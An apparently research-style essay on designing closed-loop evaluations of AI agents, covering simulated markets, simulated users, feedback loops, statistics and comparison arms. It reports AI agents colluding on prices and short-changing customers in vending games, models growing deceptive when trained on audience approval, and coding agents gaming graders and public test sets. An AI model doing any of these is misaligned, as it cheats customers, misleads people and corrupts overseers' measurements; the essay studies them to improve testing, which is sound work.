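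Sol paid $655 in refunds and still won. If that total also covers six games, it comes to about $109 a game, or 1.5% of Sol's final balance. Opus 5 gained very little by ignoring its customers, and would still have finished second if it had paid them as much as Sol did.

In a newer round, from September 2026, Andon Labs ran four games between GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. Sol won three, and none of the models colluded. Opus 5 had proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games, but Opus 5.5 considered the idea about thirty times and rejected it each time.

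The table compares the solo and Arena balances of the models that have both.

| Arena round | Model | Solo balance | Arena balance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | about $7,000 | −37% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | about $7,400 | −23% |
| September | GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| September | Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

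Every model made less money with rivals nearby. In each round, one pair of models also switched order. Opus 5 was ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol when each ran alone but behind it in the Arena, and Grok 4.7 went from ahead of Opus 5.5 to slightly behind it.

These reversals may be due to chance. Andon Labs gives a margin of about $2,100 for Opus 5's solo average and $1,300 for Sol's. Whether these are standard deviations over five runs or standard errors, the $1,562 gap between the two models is less than one and a half standard errors, so their solo order is uncertain. Grok and Opus 5.5 differ by only $164 in the Arena, over four games. The clearest result is that GPT-6 Sol finished well ahead of the other two in both settings, which suggests that solo results partly predict Arena results.

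### Scores that depend on the rivals

An agent's Arena score would depend on its rivals even with unlimited runs and no noise. We can show this by extending the two-machine example to 30 days and giving the owners three simple strategies. Steady always charges $2. Undercutter always charges $1.90. Matcher starts at $2 and then charges whatever its rival charged the day before. The table shows each strategy's total profit against each rival.

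| Strategy | Against Steady | Against Undercutter | Against Matcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | $300 | $120 | $300 |
| Undercutter | $432 | $270 | $275 |
| Matcher | $300 | $265 | $300 |

Undercutter is the best strategy against Steady by a wide margin and the worst against Matcher. If a tester averages over all three rivals, Undercutter comes first with $326, Matcher second with $288 and Steady last with $240. If the tester then removes Steady from the rivals, Matcher comes first with $283 and Undercutter falls to $273, even though neither strategy has changed.

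Against Matcher, Undercutter makes $4.40 more than Steady would on the first day and $1 less on every later day, so its total is ahead through the fifth day and behind from the sixth. A tester who ran the game for only five days would therefore recommend Undercutter, even though Steady earns more in any longer game.

Real agents are harder to analyse because they change their strategies as they go and can talk to each other, but their results show the same dependence. The three machines in the July round made about $17,600 between them, and the three in September made about $26,600. Opus 5.5's $8,094 is higher than the winning balance in July, but the model earned it against rivals that didn't collude, may have priced differently, and bought their stock on different terms. The two balances aren't comparable without a game that includes both sets of models.

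An agent's misconduct also depends on its rivals. In the games that Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes, Claude Fable 5 was the only model that proposed fixing prices, while Claude Opus 4.8 accepted invitations from others. If Opus 4.8 had played only against models that never make such proposals, it might not have fixed prices at all. Testing an agent against such rivals therefore shows whether it starts cartels but not whether it joins them. A scripted rival that proposes a cartel in every game could test for this and would also make the results easier to compare across rounds.

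The data an agent encounters depend on its rivals' models as well as its own, so in the notation of performative prediction the distribution map would be D(θ, θ_rivals). A score for θ is therefore defined only for a specified set of rivals. Outside simulations, a company can't hold its competitors constant, so a pricing agent that did well against last year's competitors may do badly when half of them have installed the same agent.

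### Repeatable markets and real ones

The main advantage of a simulation over a real market is that a tester can start six runs from the same position, though the repetition is not exact. In the original Vending-Bench, suppliers' replies depended on a live search service and on GPT-4o, which also supplied the numbers used in the sales rule. If a tester replaces GPT-4o with a newer model, suppliers may bargain harder and customers may react differently to prices, so old and new scores no longer come from the same market. A tester can avoid this by keeping the old model and saved search results, but the simulated world then gradually goes out of date.

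The opposite approach is to use real customers. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents think up their own businesses and run them with real money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports the first results. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help. The rules banned cold outreach and required delivery within 24 hours and easy refunds.

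All 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. A site called Santa Picked Up made four sales but lost $177. An agent that spent nothing would have beaten every model, so the ranking mostly reflects how little each model spent.

The real test includes things the vending simulation leaves out, such as customers who have never heard of the shop and have no reason to trust it, but its results are much harder to interpret. Seventy-seven hours is very short for a new business, and each model had only five attempts, each with a different idea. Nobody can rerun the first week of December with the same shoppers to find out whether Santa Picked Up was a bad idea or just unlucky. In the vending simulation, a tester can change one thing, such as whether complaints to the management have any effect, and run the year again.

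Neither kind of test replaces the other. A simulation is better for finding out why an agent behaves as it does, provided it includes the relevant response. For example, if simulated customers can't lose trust, repeating the simulation won't show how a loss of trust would affect the results.

### Competing for buyers, voters and followers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied the effects of training language models to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign messages for election candidates, and social media posts about news. Another language model played a group of people who read competing messages and chose between them. El and Zou then trained the models on the messages the audience preferred.

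The training worked, but the models also became less honest:

| Setting | Gain with the audience | Rise in harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% higher vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

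This happened even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The figures on the right are relative increases, so they don't show how common disinformation became. A rise of 188.6% means the amount of disinformation nearly tripled, but the final amount could still be low if the starting amount was very low.

The feedback here changes the models' weights, so this isn't in-context reward hacking, and the results don't show that an agent would become deceptive just from reading how its earlier posts performed. The size of the effect among real buyers and voters also depends on how closely the simulated ones resemble them.

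Some evidence suggests that agents hardly respond to an audience when they aren't trained to. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) examined Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote. The site's average content stabilized quickly, but individual agents kept their own habits and adapted very little to the agents they interacted with, and none gained lasting influence over the rest. The study attributes this partly to the lack of a shared memory.

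This fits Kwon and colleagues' finding that models mostly copy their earlier attempts. But the Moltbook study observed agents that other people had set up, most of which had probably not been instructed to become popular. An agent with a clear objective and a good record of its results might adapt much more. The vending agents had both, and they did change how they treated rivals in response to what the rivals did, as when a price cut ended a truce.

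The two studies differ in several ways, so comparing them can't show which difference matters. To find out, a tester could run the same agent with the same simulated audience under three conditions: with no information about how its posts did, with that information in its context, and with retraining on the most popular posts. If deception rises only in the last condition, the developer should look first at how the training data are chosen. If deception already rises in the second, the agent's access to its own results is part of the problem, and avoiding retraining won't prevent it.

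## How far simulated users can stand in for people

A closed-loop evaluation tests an agent against the responses that the evaluation's designers built in. The customers in Vending-Bench follow a formula, which a tester can read to see what it leaves out. When a language model plays the customer, there is no formula to read, so a tester has to compare the model's behavior with that of real people.

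A tester sets up a simulated user by writing a prompt for a language model. In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer service agents, the prompt describes what the customer wants, such as returning one item and exchanging another. The model writes the customer's messages, and the agent replies and uses its tools to change the company's database. A program then checks whether the database ends up in the correct state.

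Other tests build the prompt from a real person's record. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) drew up a profile from each real session, describing the person's goal, requirements, manner and conditions for stopping. The simulated user sends the person's actual first message, then reads the agent's replies, inspects its files, and gives feedback or stops.

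A simulated user takes part in the conversation, which determines what the agent has to deal with, and may also rate the agent. It can do one of these jobs well and the other badly.

### Retail tasks with people in four countries

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's retail tasks and first changed only the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded on 67.0% of the 115 tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. This gap of almost 9 percentage points is about three standard errors, so it is probably real, although each figure comes from only three runs. A developer who upgraded the simulator between two releases of an agent could easily mistake such a gap for an improvement in the agent.

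The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the tasks. They had run each task five times with a simulated user and picked three tasks at each level of success, from 0% to 100%. To compare the two kinds of user, they computed a calibration error,

Σ wᵢ |sᵢ(people) − sᵢ(simulated)|,

where sᵢ is the agent's success rate at level i and wᵢ is the share of human conversations at that level.

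The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with US participants and an average of 50% of the time with the simulated user. These averages are close because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out, but the calibration error was 15.1 points. Tasks that always failed with the simulated user succeeded 30.8% of the time with people, while tasks that succeeded 60% of the time with the simulated user succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people.

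Task selection may explain part of the first gap. Five failures in a row on a task may be bad luck, in which case the agent would do better on another try with the same simulator. But this can't explain the second gap, since the success rate on those tasks should have risen towards the overall average of about 68% on another try. With three tasks per level, neither figure is precise.

The errors also differed between groups of speakers. The table covers participants aged 18 to 34, starting with the group that the simulated user matched best.

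| Participants | Calibration error (points) | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

The agent's success rate did not differ by a statistically significant amount between countries, but it did between US speakers of Standard American English and of African American Vernacular English, and that gap grew with age. Among people aged 55 and over, the agent succeeded 52.1% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 33.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, though the latter group had only 22 people. A test with one simulated user gives one success rate for everybody, so it would not show that the agent serves some customers much worse than others.

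Conversations with simulated users and with people also failed for different reasons. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures and 24.5% of the human ones. They blamed the user alone for 40.0% and 62.2%, respectively. The human figure may exaggerate the mistakes of real customers, because the participants were acting out someone else's errand and people are less likely to forget part of their own request.

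### Thirty-one simulators and 451 people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people work through all 165 τ-bench tasks, which cover retail and airlines, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. Three separate groups each covered every task, so the researchers could measure how much people differ. They compared 31 simulators with these groups on four aspects of conversation, on task outcomes and on ratings, and averaged the results into a score out of 100. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

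The simulators were too cooperative. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people. When something went wrong, people were more likely to complain, while GPT-4o often just suggested another approach. Simulators also disclosed too much at once, which left the agent little to find out. A typical simulated customer opened with a full name, email address, order number and date, while a person might give a first name and mention a return. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, but it had a higher success rate with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

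Simulated users rated the experience of using the agent too highly. GPT-5.1 overrated the agent's human-likeness by 55% of the scale and its overall quality by 18%, though it slightly underrated task completion.

The automatic database check doesn't show which ratings are right. People rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check as successful, and they rated 33% of the passing conversations as unsuccessful or only partly successful. The researchers conclude that the check misses much of what users care about. But customers can't see the database and may believe an agent that wrongly tells them a return has gone through, so a tester needs both the check and people's ratings.

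Some simulators came close to people when judged only on task outcomes. The calibration error between one group of people and another was 8.1 points, and GPT-4o's was 9.6. GPT-5.1 resembled people more closely overall (73.5 against GPT-4o's 71.2), but its calibration error was 17.2 points. A less lifelike simulator can therefore give a more accurate success rate. The 8.1-point error between groups of people also suggests that part of the error Seshadri and colleagues measured comes from ordinary variation between people.

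Telling a model in its prompt how simulated users differ from people doesn't reliably correct those differences. Zhou, Sun and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini in a small trial on 50 tasks. Some of its behavior became more humanlike, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

### A simulated user with a favourite agent

A simulated user that is equally generous to every agent rates them all too highly but still ranks them correctly, as Wahi pointed out for judges in general. The ranking does change if the simulated user favours one agent, and Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested whether existing methods for checking simulators would detect such favouritism.

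They replayed real sessions in which people had worked with agents on websites, games and designs. For each session they ran a normal simulated user and one with a deliberate fault. The ten faults included pursuing a different goal, stopping too early and approving broken work. One version had instructions to excuse a particular agent's errors, accept its imperfect work and give it warmer feedback. A set of checks passed if at least one of its scores was reliably lower for the faulty user.

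Three existing sets of checks, adapted from SimulatorArena, VISTA and SWE-Together, caught six, five and six of the ten faults. All three missed the favouritism. A user who favours one agent can still write naturally, keep to their goal and mention every requirement, so the bias appears only when someone compares the feedback that different agents get for similar work. The combined scores also tended to be higher for simulated users who approved broken work.

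The researchers' own set of checks caught all ten faults. The check for favouritism ranks the agents by the simulated users' reactions and compares this with a ranking based on real users. Agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's coefficient, fell by 0.04 with the biased user. SimulatorArena's measure fell by almost as much, 0.03, but missed the fault because its margin of error included zero. The new check did little better than guessing when only 10% of the replays were biased. It also requires a ranking from real users, which took about 1,000 sessions per agent in the main comparison and which a developer with a new agent won't have.

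In the same study, an ordinary simulated user gave undeserved praise without being told to. A person had asked for a YouTube channel package with a logo and banner. One agent delivered both images, while another supplied only text prompts for making them elsewhere. The simulated user called both packages "perfect".

The researchers also compared six simulators on 351 real sessions. The one that best recovered the ranking of nine agents had a Kendall's coefficient of 0.67, so it put about 30 of the 36 pairs in the right order. As with the τ-bench success rates, the simulator that behaved most like real users overall wasn't the most useful for comparing agents. It scored 0.44, or about 26 pairs.

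One of the ten faults, easily introduced by accident, is treating a person's reaction to the original agent as part of their character. If a person was annoyed because the original agent did poor work, the profile may describe them as critical, and the simulated user will then criticise a good agent too. The shop could make the same mistake by building simulated followers from a year of replies to somebody else's posts.

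### How small errors grow over many rounds

An error of two points may not matter in one conversation, but a closed-loop test carries it forward. Suppose the shop's simulated followers are slightly too forgiving, so that each post leaves their trust b points too high, and a share ρ of the existing error carries over to the next round:

e_{t+1} = ρe_t + b.

With b = 2 and ρ = 0.5, the error settles at 4 points. With ρ = 0.9, it approaches 20. If the agent responds to the extra trust by writing pushier posts, which the followers again forgive too easily, ρ may exceed 1. At ρ = 1.1, the error reaches 32 points after ten rounds and keeps growing. Checking only a single round would show an error of 2 points in all three cases.

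Nobody has measured ρ for a simulated audience, but Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) show in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* how much interaction can change the effect of a small design choice. They had models play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and described the same personality to them either plainly or in more descriptive language. Two copies of GPT-5.2 playing each other cooperated 98.2% of the time with the plain description and 23.0% with the more descriptive one. Against simple scripted opponents, the same change in wording shifted cooperation by 27 percentage points on average. Interaction also increased the effect in Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash but reduced it in DeepSeek-V3.2, so a tester can't assume that interaction always amplifies errors.

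In a second experiment, 100 simulated people with fixed opinions used a social network for 15 rounds. The researchers described these people in bullet points in some runs and in prose in others. With GPT-5.2, the choice between posting, reposting, replying and staying silent was the same 99.7% of the time, but the choice of whom to respond to matched only 55.1% of the time. By the end, interactions in the prose version were noticeably less concentrated among people who agreed with each other. A tester who checked only how often people replied would have missed this. These experiments measure how sensitive a simulation is to its design, but a simulation could give the same result under every wording and still be unlike real people.

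In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) compared one step of such a simulation with real people. They asked 391 people in the UK for their views on three topics, showed them comments from Reddit, and asked again. Six models each simulated every participant. Given the person's real starting view, five of the six showed no significant bias, but their individual predictions were off by an average of 0.64 to 0.82 points on a five-point scale. The simulated participants changed their views more often than the real ones did, but by smaller amounts. When the models also had to guess the starting view, all six were significantly biased.

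That is a problem for longer simulations, because from the second round onwards the starting view is always the model's own guess. Pohl and colleagues call the expected result "simulation drift", though they measured only one step. *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence over three rounds, from 697 groups of four people who discussed controversial topics. Simulated groups moved towards agreement much more than the human groups did. Training the models on human conversations reduced the difference.

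Different things also seem to persuade models and people. In Pohl and colleagues' study, models' rankings of how convincing the comments were had almost no correlation with participants' rankings. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used online discussions in which people had said whether a reply changed their mind. People responded more to new content and assertive language, while models responded more to formatting and closeness to the topic. An agent that improves its posts by testing them on simulated followers could therefore end up with well-formatted posts that don't persuade real people.

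### Which conclusions simulators support

The case for simulators is largely practical. Testing a single agent on τ-bench took 451 people, and a developer may want to compare twenty versions in a week. Unlike a person, who remembers the last conversation, a simulated user can start again from the same point. Simulation also lets testers study dangerous situations, such as a chatbot encouraging a user's delusions, without harming anybody.

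Some conclusions don't depend much on how realistic the simulated user is. If an agent tells a simulated customer that it has issued a refund when it hasn't, that shows the agent can make false claims of this kind, however artificial the customer. Simulators are also useful for broad comparisons between agents, particularly if several different simulators agree. But agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most simulators share faults, such as being too polite. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain with people instead, to see whether the ranking holds.

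Simulated users are much weaker evidence of how often something will happen after release, how satisfied customers will be, or which groups an agent will serve badly. Finding no problem in these tests is also weak evidence that none exists, since a cooperative simulated customer may never create the situation in which the agent fails.

### Change over weeks and months

Almost all of this validation covers single conversations or sessions of less than an hour. The side effects that worry the shop's owner, such as followers losing trust or quietly leaving, take much longer to appear.

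*Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest test, using three months of records from 200 users of the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. Models had to predict what each user would do next. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 44.55, while human annotators scored 56.11 on a sample of the tasks. The models greatly overestimated how often people would like, share or buy something, and they made different users too similar. A simulated audience with these faults would probably fail to show users gradually losing interest.

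Even this study doesn't test a closed loop. The model received the user's real history for every prediction, so its mistakes never affected later predictions. The study also couldn't show how the users would have changed with a different recommender, which is what learned models of preference change are meant to predict.

Newer simulators represent users who change. *E2Sim* (Gong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) models a person's goals and interests as they evolve, but its proposed measures assess whether the simulated life is consistent and develops coherently. A simulated life can do both without resembling what would happen to a real person. *SimAI* (2026), which bases its users on psychological models, acknowledges that it still needs validation against records of people over time.

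None of these studies shows that simulated users change over weeks with an agent as people do. Suitable human data are starting to appear. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lists experiments that followed people using chatbots for three to twelve weeks, while most simulators cover only a few sessions. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), people discussed personal decisions with an AI over 12 sessions, and a control group used no AI. Researchers could put simulated participants through the same sessions and check whether their answers change about as much as the human participants' answers did in each group. For longer periods, they would need data from companies, which hold most long-term records of ordinary use and rarely make them public.

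## How to build and read a closed-loop evaluation

With simulated followers this uncertain, a closed-loop evaluation can't predict exactly what will happen to the shop's audience. But the owner may only need to know which of two agents does more damage to the same audience, and whether the damage keeps growing. A tester could find out as follows:

1. List everything the agent can change, and where it later reads the result.
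2. Choose the objective, the side effects to measure and the final judge before the first run.
3. Set the number of rounds by the slowest effect on the list.
4. Run the agent several times from the same starting point, with some tool errors and rivals.
5. Run comparison arms, which are versions of the test with one part of the loop removed.
6. Save the environment at the end of each run, and score every agent in every saved environment.
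7. Compare whole runs with each other, not single rounds.

### What the agent can change and later read

For the shop, the list might look like this:

| The agent can change | It reads the result in | Delay | In the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its record of earlier posts | Its context | A day | Real record |
| Its notes file | Every later context | A day | Real file, with a daily copy |
| Followers' clicks | The daily count | A day | Simulated followers |
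| Followers' trust | Later clicks only | Weeks | Simulated followers with a memory |
| Competitors' posts and prices | Web searches | Days | Rival agents |
| The script that counts clicks | The daily count | None | Read-only access and a log |
| What misled customers paid | Nowhere | – | The tester's own record |

Anything the agent both changes and reads is a possible feedback loop. Nothing in the loop will correct the harm in the last row, and it will show up only in the tester's record. If a row can't respond in the simulation, the tester should report it as frozen. In Vending-Bench, the trust row would be frozen because customers have no memory.

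The list should cover everything the agent's permissions allow, including what its instructions don't mention. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent assigned to build classifiers. The agent wrote a script that called the grading service 128 times with different thresholds and kept the ones with the highest accuracy on the hidden test. The classifiers were legitimate, but much of their reported lead over earlier methods came from fitting the grader.

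### Keeping the final score out of the loop

In every round, the tester should record the objective, the side effects and the agent's full context. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) shows why recording the objective alone isn't enough. It adapts small grid games in which the agent sees one reward while the tester also keeps a hidden safety score. Training on the visible reward reliably raised that reward, but the safety score didn't improve and sometimes fell. A tester who logged only the visible reward would have seen what looked like steady progress.

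The final judge should have no part in the loop. In the essay experiment, the same model's grades were much closer to people's when it hadn't seen the earlier drafts. For the shop, the tester could collect posts from all rounds and all agents, shuffle them, and have the judge grade each one without knowing which round or agent it came from.

The final score should also differ from the one the agent reads. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, gave seven coding agents small prediction problems. Each agent edited a program, ran a scorer on a public test set, read the score and tried again until its time ran out. The researchers then scored the final program on held-out data that the agent never saw. Each type of problem offered a way to raise the public score that would fail on the held-out data:

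| Problem | Shortcut | Submissions judged to be reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Rows come from sources such as one user or device | Look up the source's average answer in the training data | 82.5% |
| Public test rows have near-copies in the training data | Copy the answer from the near-copy | 72.5% |
| Answers are coin flips | Fit the public answers | 16.3% |

Overall, the judges classified 57.1% of submissions as reward hacking. On the first two problems, the typical prediction error of these submissions was about 1.0 higher on the held-out data than on the public test, compared with 0.01 for the others. This gap shows how wrong the public score could be, but it doesn't independently confirm the labels, because the judges saw the held-out scores.

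Only the coin-flip problem was designed to test repeated queries. On the other two, a program could use the shortcut on its first attempt. Repetition alone can inflate a score. Suppose an agent guesses every answer at random 50 times and checks its score each time. With 20 rows in the public test, its best attempt will average about 75% correct, although it would score only 50% on new data. With 20,000 rows, the best attempt averages about 50.8%. The agent can do this without seeing any answers, because it learns a little about them from each score.

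Developers can cause the same leak. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of the ARC Prize, an AI competition, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024. If the shop's developer tries twenty prompts and keeps the one with the best final score, the score feeds back into the choice of prompt, forming a slower loop. The developer should set aside some unused simulated shops and score the chosen version on them once.

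Hidden data can also change a ranking. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) describes an entry that scored 45.45 on the public part of the competition and 63.64 on the hidden part, where it would have beaten several entries that were 18 points ahead of it on the public part.

Warning the agent not to cheat does not reliably prevent cheating. In BaitBench, adding a rule against leakage and similar shortcuts reduced the rate of reward hacking only from 60.2% to 54.0%. In *Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026), an explicit ban on using the public answers cut cheating from all 12 runs to one. A ban may work better when the tester can name the exact shortcut, but testers often can't do that in advance.

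### How many rounds to run

Chen, Lau and colleagues also offer some evidence on how long a test needs to be. They gave 13 coding agents 34 machine-learning tasks and up to 30 rounds, with a simulated user who kept demanding a higher public score. They found cheating in 403 of 1,326 runs. (Their conclusion gives 462, but the rates they report for each model family fit the lower number.) Cheating typically began in round 7 for GPT models and round 10 for Claude models. A five-round test would have missed more than half of the runs with cheating.

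The timing also depended on the user. In a smaller experiment with 12 runs per setting, the first exploit came on average in about round 20 with a polite user and round 4 with a demanding one. A tester who simulates a polite user may therefore need many more rounds to see an exploit.

A reasonable minimum length for the run is the time the agent needs to discover a trick, plus the longest delay on the list, plus enough rounds to see a trend. If the shop's agent finds false scarcity by day 10 and followers begin to leave 20 days later, a 30-day test would end just as the harm begins, while a 60-day test would leave a month to observe it. The run should also be long enough for the harness to start summarising old material, since a summary may drop a warning and keep "urgency works". If the agent knows the end date, the tester should look at the last few rounds separately, because the agent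 may stop accounting for later consequences.

### Tool errors and rivals

The tester should try several levels of tool errors, because in Wan and colleagues' experiment GPT-3.5's unsafe behaviour first rose and then fell as errors increased. The tester should also make some of the feedback wrong but plausible, like the swapped test answers in COBALT.

An evaluation with competing agents also needs a baseline in which the agent works alone. Wan and colleagues had four copies of a model write tweets at the same time. After each round, GPT-3.5 chose the most engaging tweet, and all four copies started the next round from it. Toxicity rose in 68.9% of runs with GPT-4, which they present as evidence that competition reinforces the harm. But it rose in 76.0% of runs when GPT-4 worked alone. The figures for GPT-3.5 were 50.0% with competition and 54.5% without. Competition may matter in other settings,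 but this experiment gives no sign that it made toxicity more likely to rise.

The four rivals were also copies of the same model, so they probably produced similar ideas. A better test would include different models and a few scripted rivals.

### Repeating whole runs

Sixty days of posts from one run depend on each other, because the followers on day 31 result from the first 30 days. Treating each day as an independent observation is called pseudoreplication. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the example of a network simulation that sends a million packets in a single run, which it counts as one experiment observed a million times. It recommends reducing each run to one number, such as its average, and comparing those numbers.

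The difference can be large. If any two rounds of a run have a correlation of 0.5, the number of independent observations that 60 rounds are worth, for estimating an average, is

60 / (1 + 59 × 0.5) ≈ 2.

The same applies to agents that share an environment. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) let eight copies of a model talk to each other for 30 rounds and argue that the eight together count as one observation.

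The number of runs limits what a test can establish. Zheng and colleagues use an exact permutation test, which measures how often a random division of the runs into two groups would separate the results at least as clearly as the real one. With three runs per agent, there are 20 possible divisions. Even if every run of one agent beats every run of the other, the reverse division is just as extreme, so the p-value can't be lower than 2/20, or 0.10. With four runs per agent, the minimum is 2/70, or about 0.03.

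That is enough only for very clear differences. For smaller ones, a standard approximation is

runs per agent ≈ 16σ²/δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the difference the tester wants to detect. This gives an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks and often found a σ of around 1.5 percentage points. The tester would then need 9 runs per agent to detect a difference of two points and 36 to detect one point. Setting the model's temperature to zero, which should make it always choose its most likely output, didn't remove the variation. Runs usually diverged within the first few percent of their text, and the small differences led to different solutions.

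Runs in a responsive environment will probably vary more, since each can also end up with a different audience. For this reason, *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) simulated an online forum 30 times, for 30 days each.

Thirty runs of one simulated shop show only how the agent does at that shop. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found that repeating the same coding problems could narrow the margin of error by at most 23%, and recommends spending the money on more problems. Suppose results vary with a standard deviation of 6 points between shops and another 6 between runs at the same shop. With 24 runs, six runs at each of four shops give a standard error of 3.2 points, while two runs at each of twelve shops give 2.1. The second run at each shop is useful because it shows how much of the variation is luck.

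### Comparison arms

If trust has fallen by day 60, the cause could be the agent's initial habits, what it learned from its results, or the season. The tester can separate these with three more arms. The results in this table are invented, and trust starts at 80 in every arm that has simulated followers:

| Arm | What happens | False claims per 10 posts, day 60 | Trust, day 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
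| Full loop | The agent acts, the followers respond and the agent remembers | 4 | 55 |
| Replayed environment | The agent reads a recording of someone else's posts and clicks, and its own posts have no effect | 2 | – |
| Idle agent | The simulation runs, but the agent posts nothing | – | 77 |
| Memory cleared | The agent posts and the followers respond, but its context and notes are empty each morning | 1 | 70 |

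The difference between the full loop and the idle agent is the agent's total effect on its environment. Trust fell by 25 points in the full loop and by 3 with the idle agent, so the agent accounts for 22. The arm with cleared memory shows that 7 of those points come from the agent's initial habits. The other 15 come from memory, either because the agent responds to its results or because it copies its earlier posts.

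The replayed environment isolates the effect of the agent reading the consequences of its own actions. Here, the agent makes two false claims per ten posts after reading a long record of someone else's work, and four after reading a record of its own. If it made four in both cases, the length of the context would be a more likely cause than the feedback.

These differences won't always be additive, since memory may do more harm once the followers have changed. "Idle" also needs a definition. Silence is unusual for a shop that has always posted daily, so the employee's plain posts may be a better baseline.

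*mini-psych-agent* (Cao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared replay with a full loop. It gave agents four psychological tasks and measured how closely the agents' choices matched those of a model trained on human data. In the replay arm, the environment followed a sequence of recorded choices and wrote them into the agent's memory, whatever the agent had proposed. The agent's proposals differed from the recorded choices 43% to 53% of the time. In one task, the full-loop and replay agents faced different options in two-thirds of rounds.

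The best of four memory designs differed between replay and the full loop in four of eight comparisons. Each design had only five runs, so some of these differences are probably due to chance. If the rankings were purely random, we would expect the best design to differ in about six of the eight. The average benefit of memory was larger in replay, but the difference was within the margin of error. The experiment clearly shows that agents enter different situations when their actions affect the environment, but it is weaker evidence that using replay leads to choosing the wrong design.

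Zheng and colleagues' study shows why it matters to include an arm without feedback. Copies of Qwen3-122B answered a short personality questionnaire before and after discussing a budget. Summed over five traits, their answers shifted 0.92 points more in one scenario and 0.91 more in the other than those of copies given the same instructions but no discussion. Copies that wrote the same amount of text alone also shifted more than that baseline, by 0.69 and 0.71 points, or about three-quarters of the effect. The difference between discussing and writing alone was not statistically significant in either scenario, so most of what looked like social influence may come from writing at length.

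Clearing the memory shows whether the agent's history matters, but not which part of it. *ReplayLens* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) changes one thing at a time, either swapping the scores of past actions or reordering the records while keeping each score with its action. In one experiment, pairs of small trained models made identical decisions with the original history and with none. Reordering the records changed none of one model's decisions in each pair and 54% to 80% of the other's.

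Xu and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra on a choice between four sampling strategies. Swapping the scores changed its decisions but reordering the records did not, so it was following the scores. Kwon and colleagues, by contrast, found that models mostly copy earlier attempts and ignore their scores. However, choosing from four labelled options is much easier than working out why one program scored higher than another, and GPT-6 Astra is far stronger than the models Kwon and colleagues tested. Testers should therefore run the swap on their own agent instead of relying on either result.

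### The cross-evaluation table

The arms explain how one agent behaves. To choose between two, the tester saves the environment each one leaves behind and scores both agents in both, with their memories cleared. The scores in this example are invented, and higher is better:

| Agent | Untouched environment | Environment A leaves | Environment B leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 58 | 72 |
| B | 66 | 57 | 69 |

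In a static test, which uses the first column, A scores 70 and B scores 66. In a closed-loop test, each agent works in the environment it has made, so B scores higher, with 69 to A's 58.

A scores higher than B in every column, so it is the more skilful agent when both are tested in the same environment. But A's changes to the environment lowered its own score by 12 points and B's by 9, compared with the untouched environment. B's changes raised A's score by 2 points and its own by 3. B therefore leads by 11 points in the closed-loop test because its better environment gives it an advantage of 12 to 14 points, which outweighs its disadvantage in skill of 1 to 3 points.

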